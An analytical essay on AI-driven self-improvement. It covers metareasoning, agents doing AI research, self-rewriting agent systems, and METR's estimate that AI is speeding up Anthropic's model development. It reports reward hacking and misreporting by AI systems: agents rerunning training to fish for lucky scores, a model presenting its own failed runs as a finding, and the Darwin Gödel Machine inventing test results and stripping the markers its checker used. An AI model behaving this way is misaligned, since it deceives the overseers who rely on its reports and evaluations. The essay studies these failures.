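Another way to save money is to send easy requests to a smaller model. Suppose a large model costs 10 times as much per request as a small one, and the small one can handle 70% of requests. A router that always chose correctly would cut the average cost to 37% of the large model's. A company could instead try the small model on every request and pass its failures to the large one, which would cut the average cost to 40%, but it would need a reliable way to detect those failures.

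In 2024, before reasoning models were common, Snell and colleagues tested this kind of allocation on mathematics problems. Adapting the method to each problem's difficulty made computation more than four times as effective as generating many answers and picking the best.

A more recent gain was smaller because it was measured against a fixed policy that was already sensible, which left less waste to remove. Jaiswal (2026), in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, studied how to generate images that meet several requirements at once. A second model inspected each image and decided whether to edit it, start again, go back to an earlier version or stop. With a budget of 16 images, two parallel attempts with eight rounds each did slightly better than 16 separate attempts or one attempt with 16 rounds. Jaiswal then added a router that chose a different mix of attempts and rounds for each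 request. It solved nearly as many requests as the best fixed mix and used about 30% less computation, a multiplier of about 1.4.

Gains between generations of models are harder to interpret. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The 47% reduction in time is large, though it is based on simulated response times. A newer model may also finish sooner because it makes fewer mistakes or generates text faster, so better control over its thinking may explain only part of the reduction.

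Splitting a long input into separate calls can save computation too. An agent might write a short program that cuts a million-token archive into a hundred pieces, runs the model once on each, and collects the answers. A standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so reading the whole archive at once takes about 500 billion comparisons, while reading the pieces separately takes about 5 billion. The overall saving is much less than a hundredfold, because the rest of the model's work grows in proportion to the length, so splitting the input doesn't reduce it. The agent may also miss an answer that depends on connecting details in different pieces.

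### What to keep in memory

An agent that works for hours also has to decide what stays in its context. Suppose it takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. If it rereads everything at every step, it processes about 5 million tokens altogether. If it keeps only the latest 10,000 tokens and a 2,000-token summary of everything older, it processes about 1.1 million.

The real saving is usually smaller, because the software running the model can store the model's internal results for text it has already read. These results depend on all the text that came before, so if an agent deletes something near the start of its context, the model has to process everything after it again. An agent that deleted text from its context at every step could use more computation than one that never deleted anything.

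Summaries and deletions also lose information. The full output of a program that ran correctly is usually safe to drop, but a record of a failed attempt might stop the agent from repeating it. Agents can store such records as notes outside the context. Zhou and colleagues describe several ways to organise them. ReasoningBank saves strategies from past attempts, whether the model judged them successes or failures. TTSE keeps facts about the environment separate from procedures for particular tasks. A-MEM revises the links between related notes.

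Keeping a record is only useful if the model can learn from it, and current models are not very good at this. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, again and again, and Epoch found little evidence that they learned from experience.

### Choosing what to learn from

During training, the equivalent choice is which examples to use computation on. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem several times, and the update favours the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. If every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from it. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time produces a mix of successes and failures in more than 99% of cases, compared with only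 about 8% for a problem it solves 1% of the time.

If 800 out of 1,000 problems are far too easy or far too hard, skipping them saves 80% of the computation, a fivefold gain. But the trainer has to keep checking the skipped problems, because some of the hard ones will come within reach as the model improves. The gain can't exceed fivefold, since the model still has to practise on the other 200.

A model that sets its own exercises can avoid running out of suitable problems. AlphaZero got well-matched practice automatically because its opponent always had the same ability. In other subjects, the model has to judge the difficulty itself and needs a reliable way to check the answers. Selecting exercises can also take a lot of compute, as it did in SEAL.

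Patel and Han found a twelvefold gain from newer pretraining text, which is probably the largest measured gain related to choosing data, though the gain may be smaller for large models. Selection was only part of the change in the data, and people had done much of the work.

### Choosing experiments

For an AI that does AI research, the most valuable choice may be which experiments to run. An experiment is worth running if its result could change what the laboratory does next. Tests of today's agents suggest they often choose experiments badly.

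Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new method for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after an adjustment for slower training, and it seems to have copied older methods.

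Both agents used some of their computation to repeat nearly identical training runs in order to get a higher score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of a model. The agents could learn almost nothing from these runs about whether the method worked, but the runs were a sensible use of chips if an agent's aim was just to report a high score. Better metareasoning would not have prevented this, because an agent with the wrong aim would only have pursued lucky scores more efficiently.

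The agents also had difficulties beyond choosing an idea, since newer models that had probably seen the published method in training still failed to match its results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a whole research project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

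In both runs, the agent left more than half of its $3,000 unspent, although it could monitor its spending and its instructions encouraged it to use the rest. It rushed through the early exploration in a few hours and dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. After that, it never fundamentally changed its approach. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised, and they never recommended acceptance. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its findings.

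These agents needed to think more, and about different things. Their behaviour resembles the shortcut that treats the next step as the last. Redesigning a study takes many steps, and the first few make the paper worse, whereas adding another caveat immediately makes it slightly better. The resemblance may be superficial, but it suggests that training a model to be brief could make this problem worse.

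The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were very low, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all of the same failures.

Newer models have similar weaknesses. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Checking a few failed runs would have taken very little time and could have changed the conclusion.

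*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a further round that Epoch AI published in November 2026. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this preference will underestimate how much a second attempt would improve its work, so it is unlikely to make one.

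Progress may be fast, though. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against Epoch's standard in the November results, up from 65% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, in the results published in October. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% in November, even though it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The benchmarks don't seem to measure something that matters in real work, and judgement about when work is good enough could be part of it.

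Agents choose much better when they can score every attempt quickly and with little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. This is good evidence that agents can direct a search without human guidance, but a bad choice wastes less time and compute when tests are this quick.

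Remembering earlier experiments could improve later choices. Jaiswal gave agents six machine-learning tasks, with 40 attempts at each, and let some of the agents save lessons that applied across tasks. One agent learned to look for data-loading delays while working with images of cassava plants, then checked for them before changing the model on a task with pictures of dogs and cats. The shared memory helped on four tasks, made almost no difference on one and did harm on another. The results are preliminary, and every training run lasted at most ten minutes.

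### Is the gain limited to recovering waste?

There is a simple argument that this route can't drive a takeoff. If a share w of an AI's computation achieves nothing, perfect allocation multiplies its useful work by

1 / (1 − w)

In the example with ten problems, 55% of the computation was wasted, so the gain was about 2.2-fold. If 90% is wasted, the gain is 10-fold. A 500-fold gain would require 99.8% to be wasted now. An AI that already allocated its effort perfectly would gain nothing. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* calls this potential for improvement the "metareasoning gap", and finds that its techniques work best when the gap is large.

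The argument seems right for ordinary use of a trained model. A laboratory that got 2.2 times as much work from its AI researchers would achieve just over one of the nine doublings that a rapid takeoff needs, and it could not get the same saving again.

Choosing well makes a bigger difference in research because most ideas fail. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, ten of them work, and testing each one takes one unit of effort. Testing them all takes 100 units per success. If an AI can rank the ideas so that the top 100 include five of the ten that work, testing only those takes 20 units per success, a fivefold gain. Finding the other five would take 180 units each, so the gain lasts only while the laboratory has new ideas to rank. AI can easily produce more ideas, although they may not be as good on average.

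The largest possible gain in this example is a hundredfold, which would require testing only ideas that work. Nobody could reach it in practice, because tests are for finding out what nobody knows yet, and a failed test can also show which idea to try next. Still, there is far more room for improvement here than in reducing the waste in answering ordinary questions.

The main reply to the argument from waste is that choosing experiments better makes all later research more productive. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every six months and only experiments limit its growth. A fivefold improvement in choosing experiments would shorten the next doubling to about five weeks. In the basic feedback model with r = 1.2, nine doublings would then take about seven months instead of three years, which is close to a rapid takeoff even though the improvement happens only once. At r = 0.7, nine doublings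 would take almost four years even with the improvement. The speed-up would also be smaller if long training runs or a shortage of good ideas limited progress.

The effect on a takeoff is larger if judgement keeps improving. In the earlier example with r = 0.9, progress slowed down unless every doubling also made AI researchers 10% more productive. If the first doubling takes a month, that extra 10% cuts the time for nine doublings from 12.5 months to 8.4. Over all nine, productivity has to rise only about 2.4-fold, far below the hundredfold ceiling in the example with 1,000 ideas. So better judgement could sustain an acceleration for long enough to matter, even if the total gain is limited.

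The harder question is how an AI would acquire that judgement. *rTaste* (2026) tests an agent's judgement directly by giving it a published paper as inspiration and letting it choose its own research questions and methods. Training this judgement is more difficult than testing it, because an agent learns whether a choice was good only after someone runs the experiment. Agents can practise on thousands of ten-minute runs, but a laboratory can run very few experiments at full size. Small runs can also be misleading, as they often were in the search that produced Lion.

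## Can an AI improve the procedure by which it improves itself?

An AI that gets better at its work may or may not get better at finding the next improvement. Researchers have tried to achieve both with small systems that rewrite their own code.

### Getting better at a task and getting better at improving

Suppose a coding agent consists of a language model with fixed weights and some code around it, and can fix 20 out of 100 bugs. The code includes a procedure the agent follows to improve itself: look at one bug it failed to fix, work out what went wrong, change the code, and keep the change if the score rises.

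Suppose the agent can only replace whole files, which often introduces new errors. If it writes itself a tool that replaces single lines, and the number of bugs it fixes rises from 20 to 25, it has improved at the task. Suppose it instead changes its improvement procedure, so that it studies ten failures before choosing a change and records which earlier changes helped. It still fixes 20 bugs that day. But if each later change lets it fix three more bugs, compared with one more for the agent with the line-editing tool, it will be ahead after three changes, with 29 bugs fixed to the other agent's 28.

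A single change can improve both an agent's task performance and the procedure by which it improves itself, because an agent that edits files more reliably also edits its own code more reliably. But a rising task score doesn't show that the procedure, which Liu and colleagues call the improver, has got better. A fair test would give the old and new procedures the same starting agent and the same number of attempts, then compare how much each one improves the agent.

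### EURISKO

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, a program that explored mathematics by changing short pieces of code that each represented a concept. For example, code that checked whether two lists had the same length represented the equality of two numbers. The program used hundreds of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose what to change next, but it did not change the heuristics themselves, which Lenat had written.

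Lenat began EURISKO in 1976 to remove that limit. It treated heuristics as concepts too, so one heuristic could change another, or itself. The program achieved little for about five years, until Lenat found a better way to represent the heuristics. In 1981 and 1982 it designed fleets that won the American championship of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. But Lenat guided the search, and he gave himself more than half the credit for the first win.

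EURISKO's self-improvement never became self-sustaining. Lenat later explained that the Automated Mathematician had worked because its concepts were only a few lines of code, so a small change often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. Heuristics are longer and depend on knowledge of their subject, so a small change usually turns a good one into nonsense. People also had to supply that knowledge for each new subject. Lenat found this so frustrating that he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

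### The Gödel machine

EURISKO changed its rules without first proving that the changes would help. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and known facts about its surroundings. While the program runs, a proof searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite of the code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further. If it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite it too.

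According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), self-rewriting systems of this kind became feasible only with powerful language-model agents, which don't use proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the lack of proofs with the example of giving a coding agent a new testing tool. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the tasks it meets. A tool that works well in one setup may confuse the agent in another.

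Some changes are easy to prove useful, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that always gives the same output. But proving that the testing tool is useful would require an exact description of how billions of weights respond to it, and of every kind of task the agent will receive. Greater mathematical ability doesn't supply that description. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-written, computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a hard problem about quantum computers, but mathematicians had already stated that conjecture precisely. Nobody can describe the agent's future tasks, such as next month's bug reports, with the same precision.

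### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and their colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, begins with an archive of one coding agent. The agent uses a language model with frozen weights and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few working descendants:

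weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no working children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick the lower-scoring agent. Every agent with an imperfect score has some chance of being picked as a parent.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is the child.

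The child first attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200 on one of the two benchmarks. A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. A poor agent can therefore lead to a good one. In one run, the line of agents that led to the best one got worse twice.

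Zhang and colleagues ran the whole process for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also ran versions with one part of the system removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always picks the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
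| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were simple. The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file. They also learned to try a problem several times and have a model choose the best answer.

The fourth row matters most here, because the starting agent made all the changes and the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two thirds of the full gain. Letting each agent modify itself added another 11 points. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%, which is more direct evidence that the agents had become better at changing agents.

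Some of the extra 11 points may, however, come from extra spending. The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with the fixed modifier cost about $10,000. But the fixed version's gains had tapered off early, so a longer run might not have helped it much.

The agents could not edit the archive, the rule for picking parents, the tests or the step in which o1 proposed an improvement. The language model's weights also stayed fixed, which matters because a better model can improve performance as much as the whole search did. On Polyglot, the evolved agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini, while the original agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

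The new code also didn't always help other models much. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

Later systems changed how the search picks parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the results of its family of descendants, because the agent's own score poorly predicts theirs. If agent A scores 40% and its family solves 90 of 300 tasks, while agent B scores 35% and its family solves 150 of 300, the search will tend to build on B. This comes closer to selecting agents for their ability to improve.

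### Hyperagents make the procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine works because changing an agent is itself a programming task. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code. In *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove this dependence on programming.

A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own instructions. The meta agent starts with only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The language model, the archive, the tests and (in the main experiments) the rule for picking parents stay fixed.

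Although nobody had designed the new system for programming, it did about as well on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers then ran it for 100 rounds on two other jobs at once. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agent practised writing rewards for walking, and was then tested on writing rewards that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, which the robot does best by jumping.

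| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Starting meta agent makes all the changes | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.59 | 0.35 |

These are medians of five runs. The advantage over the version with a fixed meta agent is statistically significant, but the advantage over the hand-adapted version is not. The starting score of zero in paper review exaggerates the gain, because the initial agent's answers were in the wrong format and part of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer.

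The best evidence about the procedure comes from a test in a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze their meta agents and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The score rose from 0.00 to 0.63, while the original meta agent made no progress in the typical run. Transferring only the evolved meta agent produced a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the task agent. So the useful part was the procedure for making improvements, which a rising task score alone can't show.

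The evolved meta agents had learned to keep records. One wrote code to track scores across generations. Another stored notes on past failures, including a version of its paper reviewer that had overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers. It also stored a plan for stricter rules. Keeping records helps with almost any subject, which probably explains why the practice transferred.

The transfer result has the same weakness as the paper-review score, since the initial graders also scored zero because of their format. The test that started with ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, better indicates the practical gain. After 200 rounds, the system raised ProofAutoGrader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

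### What the evaluator can't distinguish

All these systems depend on a test or judge for evaluation. If two agents get the same score, the search has no basis for selecting the better one. Once an agent passes every test, the tests can't measure further progress.

Small improvements are even harder to detect, because test scores vary by chance. Suppose 80 agents are equally good and each would solve 40% of tasks in the long run. If each attempts 60 tasks, the luckiest will score about 55%. Retesting the best agents on more tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, removes much of this error, but telling a 42% agent from a 40% agent with reasonable confidence would require testing each on about 4,800 separate tasks. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid, $350 for 60 tasks on SWE-bench, that would cost about $28,000 per agent, more than the entire 80-round run. Giving both agents the same tasks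 would reduce the number needed, but if a loop depends on many small gains, much of its budget would still go to measuring them.

Search can also find flaws in the evaluator. EURISKO rated each heuristic for its usefulness, and one new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest rating possible. Lenat eventually found that it did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

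The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar four decades later. Its language model sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had not run, and invented the results. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop this. They put special markers in the records of real tool use, and a hidden checker looked for markers that the model had copied into ordinary text. After only two changes, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, so a search that looked only at scores would have chosen the agent that cheated.

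Better search makes this problem worse, because it finds flaws as efficiently as it finds real improvements.

### The Red Queen method

One response is to improve the evaluator along with the agents, as in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 University of Cambridge article about the project, Iacob explains that a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve.

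If the evaluator changed all the time, nobody could tell whether a higher score meant a better agent or a more lenient evaluator. The method therefore divides the search into periods and keeps the evaluator fixed within each one. During each period, the search also produces new evaluators and tests them on examples that people have labelled, such as mathematical proofs with expert grades. At the end of the period, a new evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better on those examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and retests old agents only when the search returns to them.

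On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the evolving judge was a code reviewer that worked alongside the benchmark's own tests. In both searches, the agents that did the tasks used GPT-6 Astra at low effort, and the meta agent that rewrote their code used it at high effort. Without evolved code, the model passed 68.8% of the held-out tasks at low effort and 83.0% at high effort. A search with a fixed evaluator raised the low-effort score to 75.0% and then stalled. The Red Queen search kept improving and reached 82.1%, almost matching the original model at high effort. At medium effort, the evolved agent passed 85.7%, and high effort did not raise that further.

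Results were less clear in work without an automatic test. Evolved agents wrote research papers, and a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of them, compared with 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search at a similar cost. But individual reviewers accepted between 2% and 81% of the same agent's papers, and no human expert graded any. In proof writing, the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. This advantage disappeared when Iacob and colleagues left their own evolved grader off the panel, with the agent averaging 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

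The method did correct one bias. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds. This correction assumes that most of the collected papers deserved rejection. If AI agents started writing excellent papers, the same rule would penalise a reviewer for accepting them.

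The method raises the limit on improvement but doesn't remove it, because the judge still depends on human labels. If there are 100 labelled examples and each new judge has to get at least one more right than the last, the judge can change at most 100 times, and it may start learning mistakes in the labels long before then. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good set of labels keeps the judge accurate but also confines it to the distinctions those labels contain. Extra goals, such as rejecting the collected papers, can push it further, but people have to choose those goals.

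### Has any system improved faster and faster?

No published system has shown a rising rate of improvement over many rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points in 80 rounds and did better than a version with a fixed modifier, but this could be only because its gains ran out later than the other version's. Zhang and colleagues say that even the Hyperagents results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

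Their mathematics-grading experiments suggest that the gains level off:

| Starting hyperagent | Meta agent | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed | 50 | 0.00 |
| Evolved on other subjects | Fixed | 50 | 0.63 |
| Original | Can change itself | 200 | 0.61 |
| Evolved on other subjects | Can change itself | 200 | 0.64 |

The evolved hyperagent matched in 50 rounds what the original achieved in 200. But with four times as many rounds and permission to keep changing its procedure, it finished only 0.01 higher, and the difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The task may explain some of this, since ProofAutoGrader scored only 0.67 on the same test. Accuracy also can't rise above 100%, so even a system improving faster and faster would eventually appear to slow down.

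The Hyperagents experiments compare an original procedure with an evolved one, which shows that the procedure improved but not whether it kept improving. A better experiment would save the meta agent after 50, 100, 150 and 200 rounds, then have each version improve the same beginner agent in a new subject, with the same number of attempts. If the beginner's gains rose by a larger amount with each later version, the procedure would be improving at a rising rate.

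The test would also have to run for a long time. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, which also accelerates in its first half. According to the University of Cambridge article, the Red Queen work is preliminary, and longer searches are needed to learn how far it can scale.

In December 2025, Weston and Foerster listed fully recursive self-improvement as still theoretical. This is where a system redesigns its own weights, data, objectives, architecture and code. Hyperagents has since let a system edit the code it uses to improve itself, and shown that the edited code can be useful in other settings. But the system's language model stays frozen, so the system can only find better ways to use abilities the model already has.

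Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that an agent could also rewrite its own training program, but left this out because it would take too much computation. Each round would also be much slower. If each change required a one-week training run and the laboratory could run two at a time, the 80 rounds that took the Darwin Gödel Machine two weeks would take 40 weeks. Testing changes on small models would be quicker, but the search would then favour whatever works on small models, as the searches for better optimizers did.

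## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and by which route?

No published self-rewriting program has improved at an increasing rate, but a company that uses AI to develop AI is a much larger feedback loop. At Anthropic, models write most of the code, run many of the experiments and help build their successors. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

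### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October at the company, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

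The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores grew after October 2025 with how fast they had grown since March 2024.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
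| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making roughly two years of progress in one. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, and a model can improve faster at those than at open-ended work. Epoch AI found that even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the standard for Epoch's employees on such work.

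METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

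Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said these were confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that the redactions cover METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

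### Could a larger model or easier tests explain the jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, scored far above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may simply have used more computation than usual, since Mythos, according to leaked information, belongs to a new tier of models larger than Claude Opus. If so, progress would slow again with later models, though perhaps it would still be faster than before Mythos.

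The newer data make this less likely. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. But the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models continue the steeper climb, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also looked at Anthropic's actual training compute, for which the earlier essay had only a guess.

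Anthropic may also have tuned its models to the benchmarks in its own index, which would raise their scores relative to Epoch AI's independent tests. Ramez Naam tried to correct for this by using Claude Opus as a reference point to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale. However, a constant difference between the two scales would not affect METR's result, because adding ten points to every score leaves the rate of growth unchanged. Tuning would affect the result only if it became stronger after October 2025.

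### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Suppose larger training runs and better software each add one unit of growth in effective compute a year, for a total of two. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total to four requires three units from software, so software progress has to triple. If software had instead contributed two thirds of the original growth, it would have to progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the required software speedup at about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

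Cotra infers labour from software progress using a Cobb-Douglas function that weights labour and experiment compute equally. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the output takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much.

Keeping up the faster pace is harder than reaching it, because the easier improvements run out sooner. Suppose software efficiency used to double every six months and now doubles every three. After six months, it has doubled twice instead of once. With r = 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work as it would have taken at the old pace, and the researchers have half the time to do it. They need four times the research output, which in Cotra's model means 16 times the labour. With r = 2, they would need 8 times the labour. Cotra estimates about 10 times, and says substantially more or less is plausible.

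This would mean that each researcher does everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Cotra compares it to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Other researchers call this serial labour acceleration. It would usually add more than giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one.

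The estimate depends heavily on the assumed acceleration. If the true figure is 1.4, as in METR's comparison with all developers, software progress needs to rise only by a factor of 1.8 and labour by a factor of about 3.2, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is still a large effect, but closer to what the evidence from Anthropic's code suggests.

### How much of the acceleration comes from research compute?

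Cotra's calculation keeps experiment compute on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks a sensible company would not have stayed on that trend. If researchers can write and launch experiments much faster, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so the company should buy more chips or move some from other work.

He uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

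software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers three times as productive, that alone makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples research compute, progress becomes three times as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how much this changes the researcher speed-up that Cotra's argument requires. The first two versions keep research compute on its old trend.

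| Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed with equal weights | Labour needed with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 | Labour needed if compute rises equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.4 | 3 |

Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. The other 20% remains unexplained.

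METR ruled out growth in *training* compute as the cause, but experiments use a separate share of the chips. It also reported no serious shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can add more. Some of METR's interviews support him. One researcher said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said the only remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute.

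Tadepalli's result assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same, however much a company adds. This is probably false, since the chips have to come from new purchases, from training or from paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, the best response is to add less compute, and AI's share of the credit is larger. He calculates that this share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips, but METR's figure would hold only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a whole year.

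Rising revenue may also explain some of the growth in compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. If that money paid for some of the new research chips, those chips would have arrived even if AI had not made the researchers any faster.

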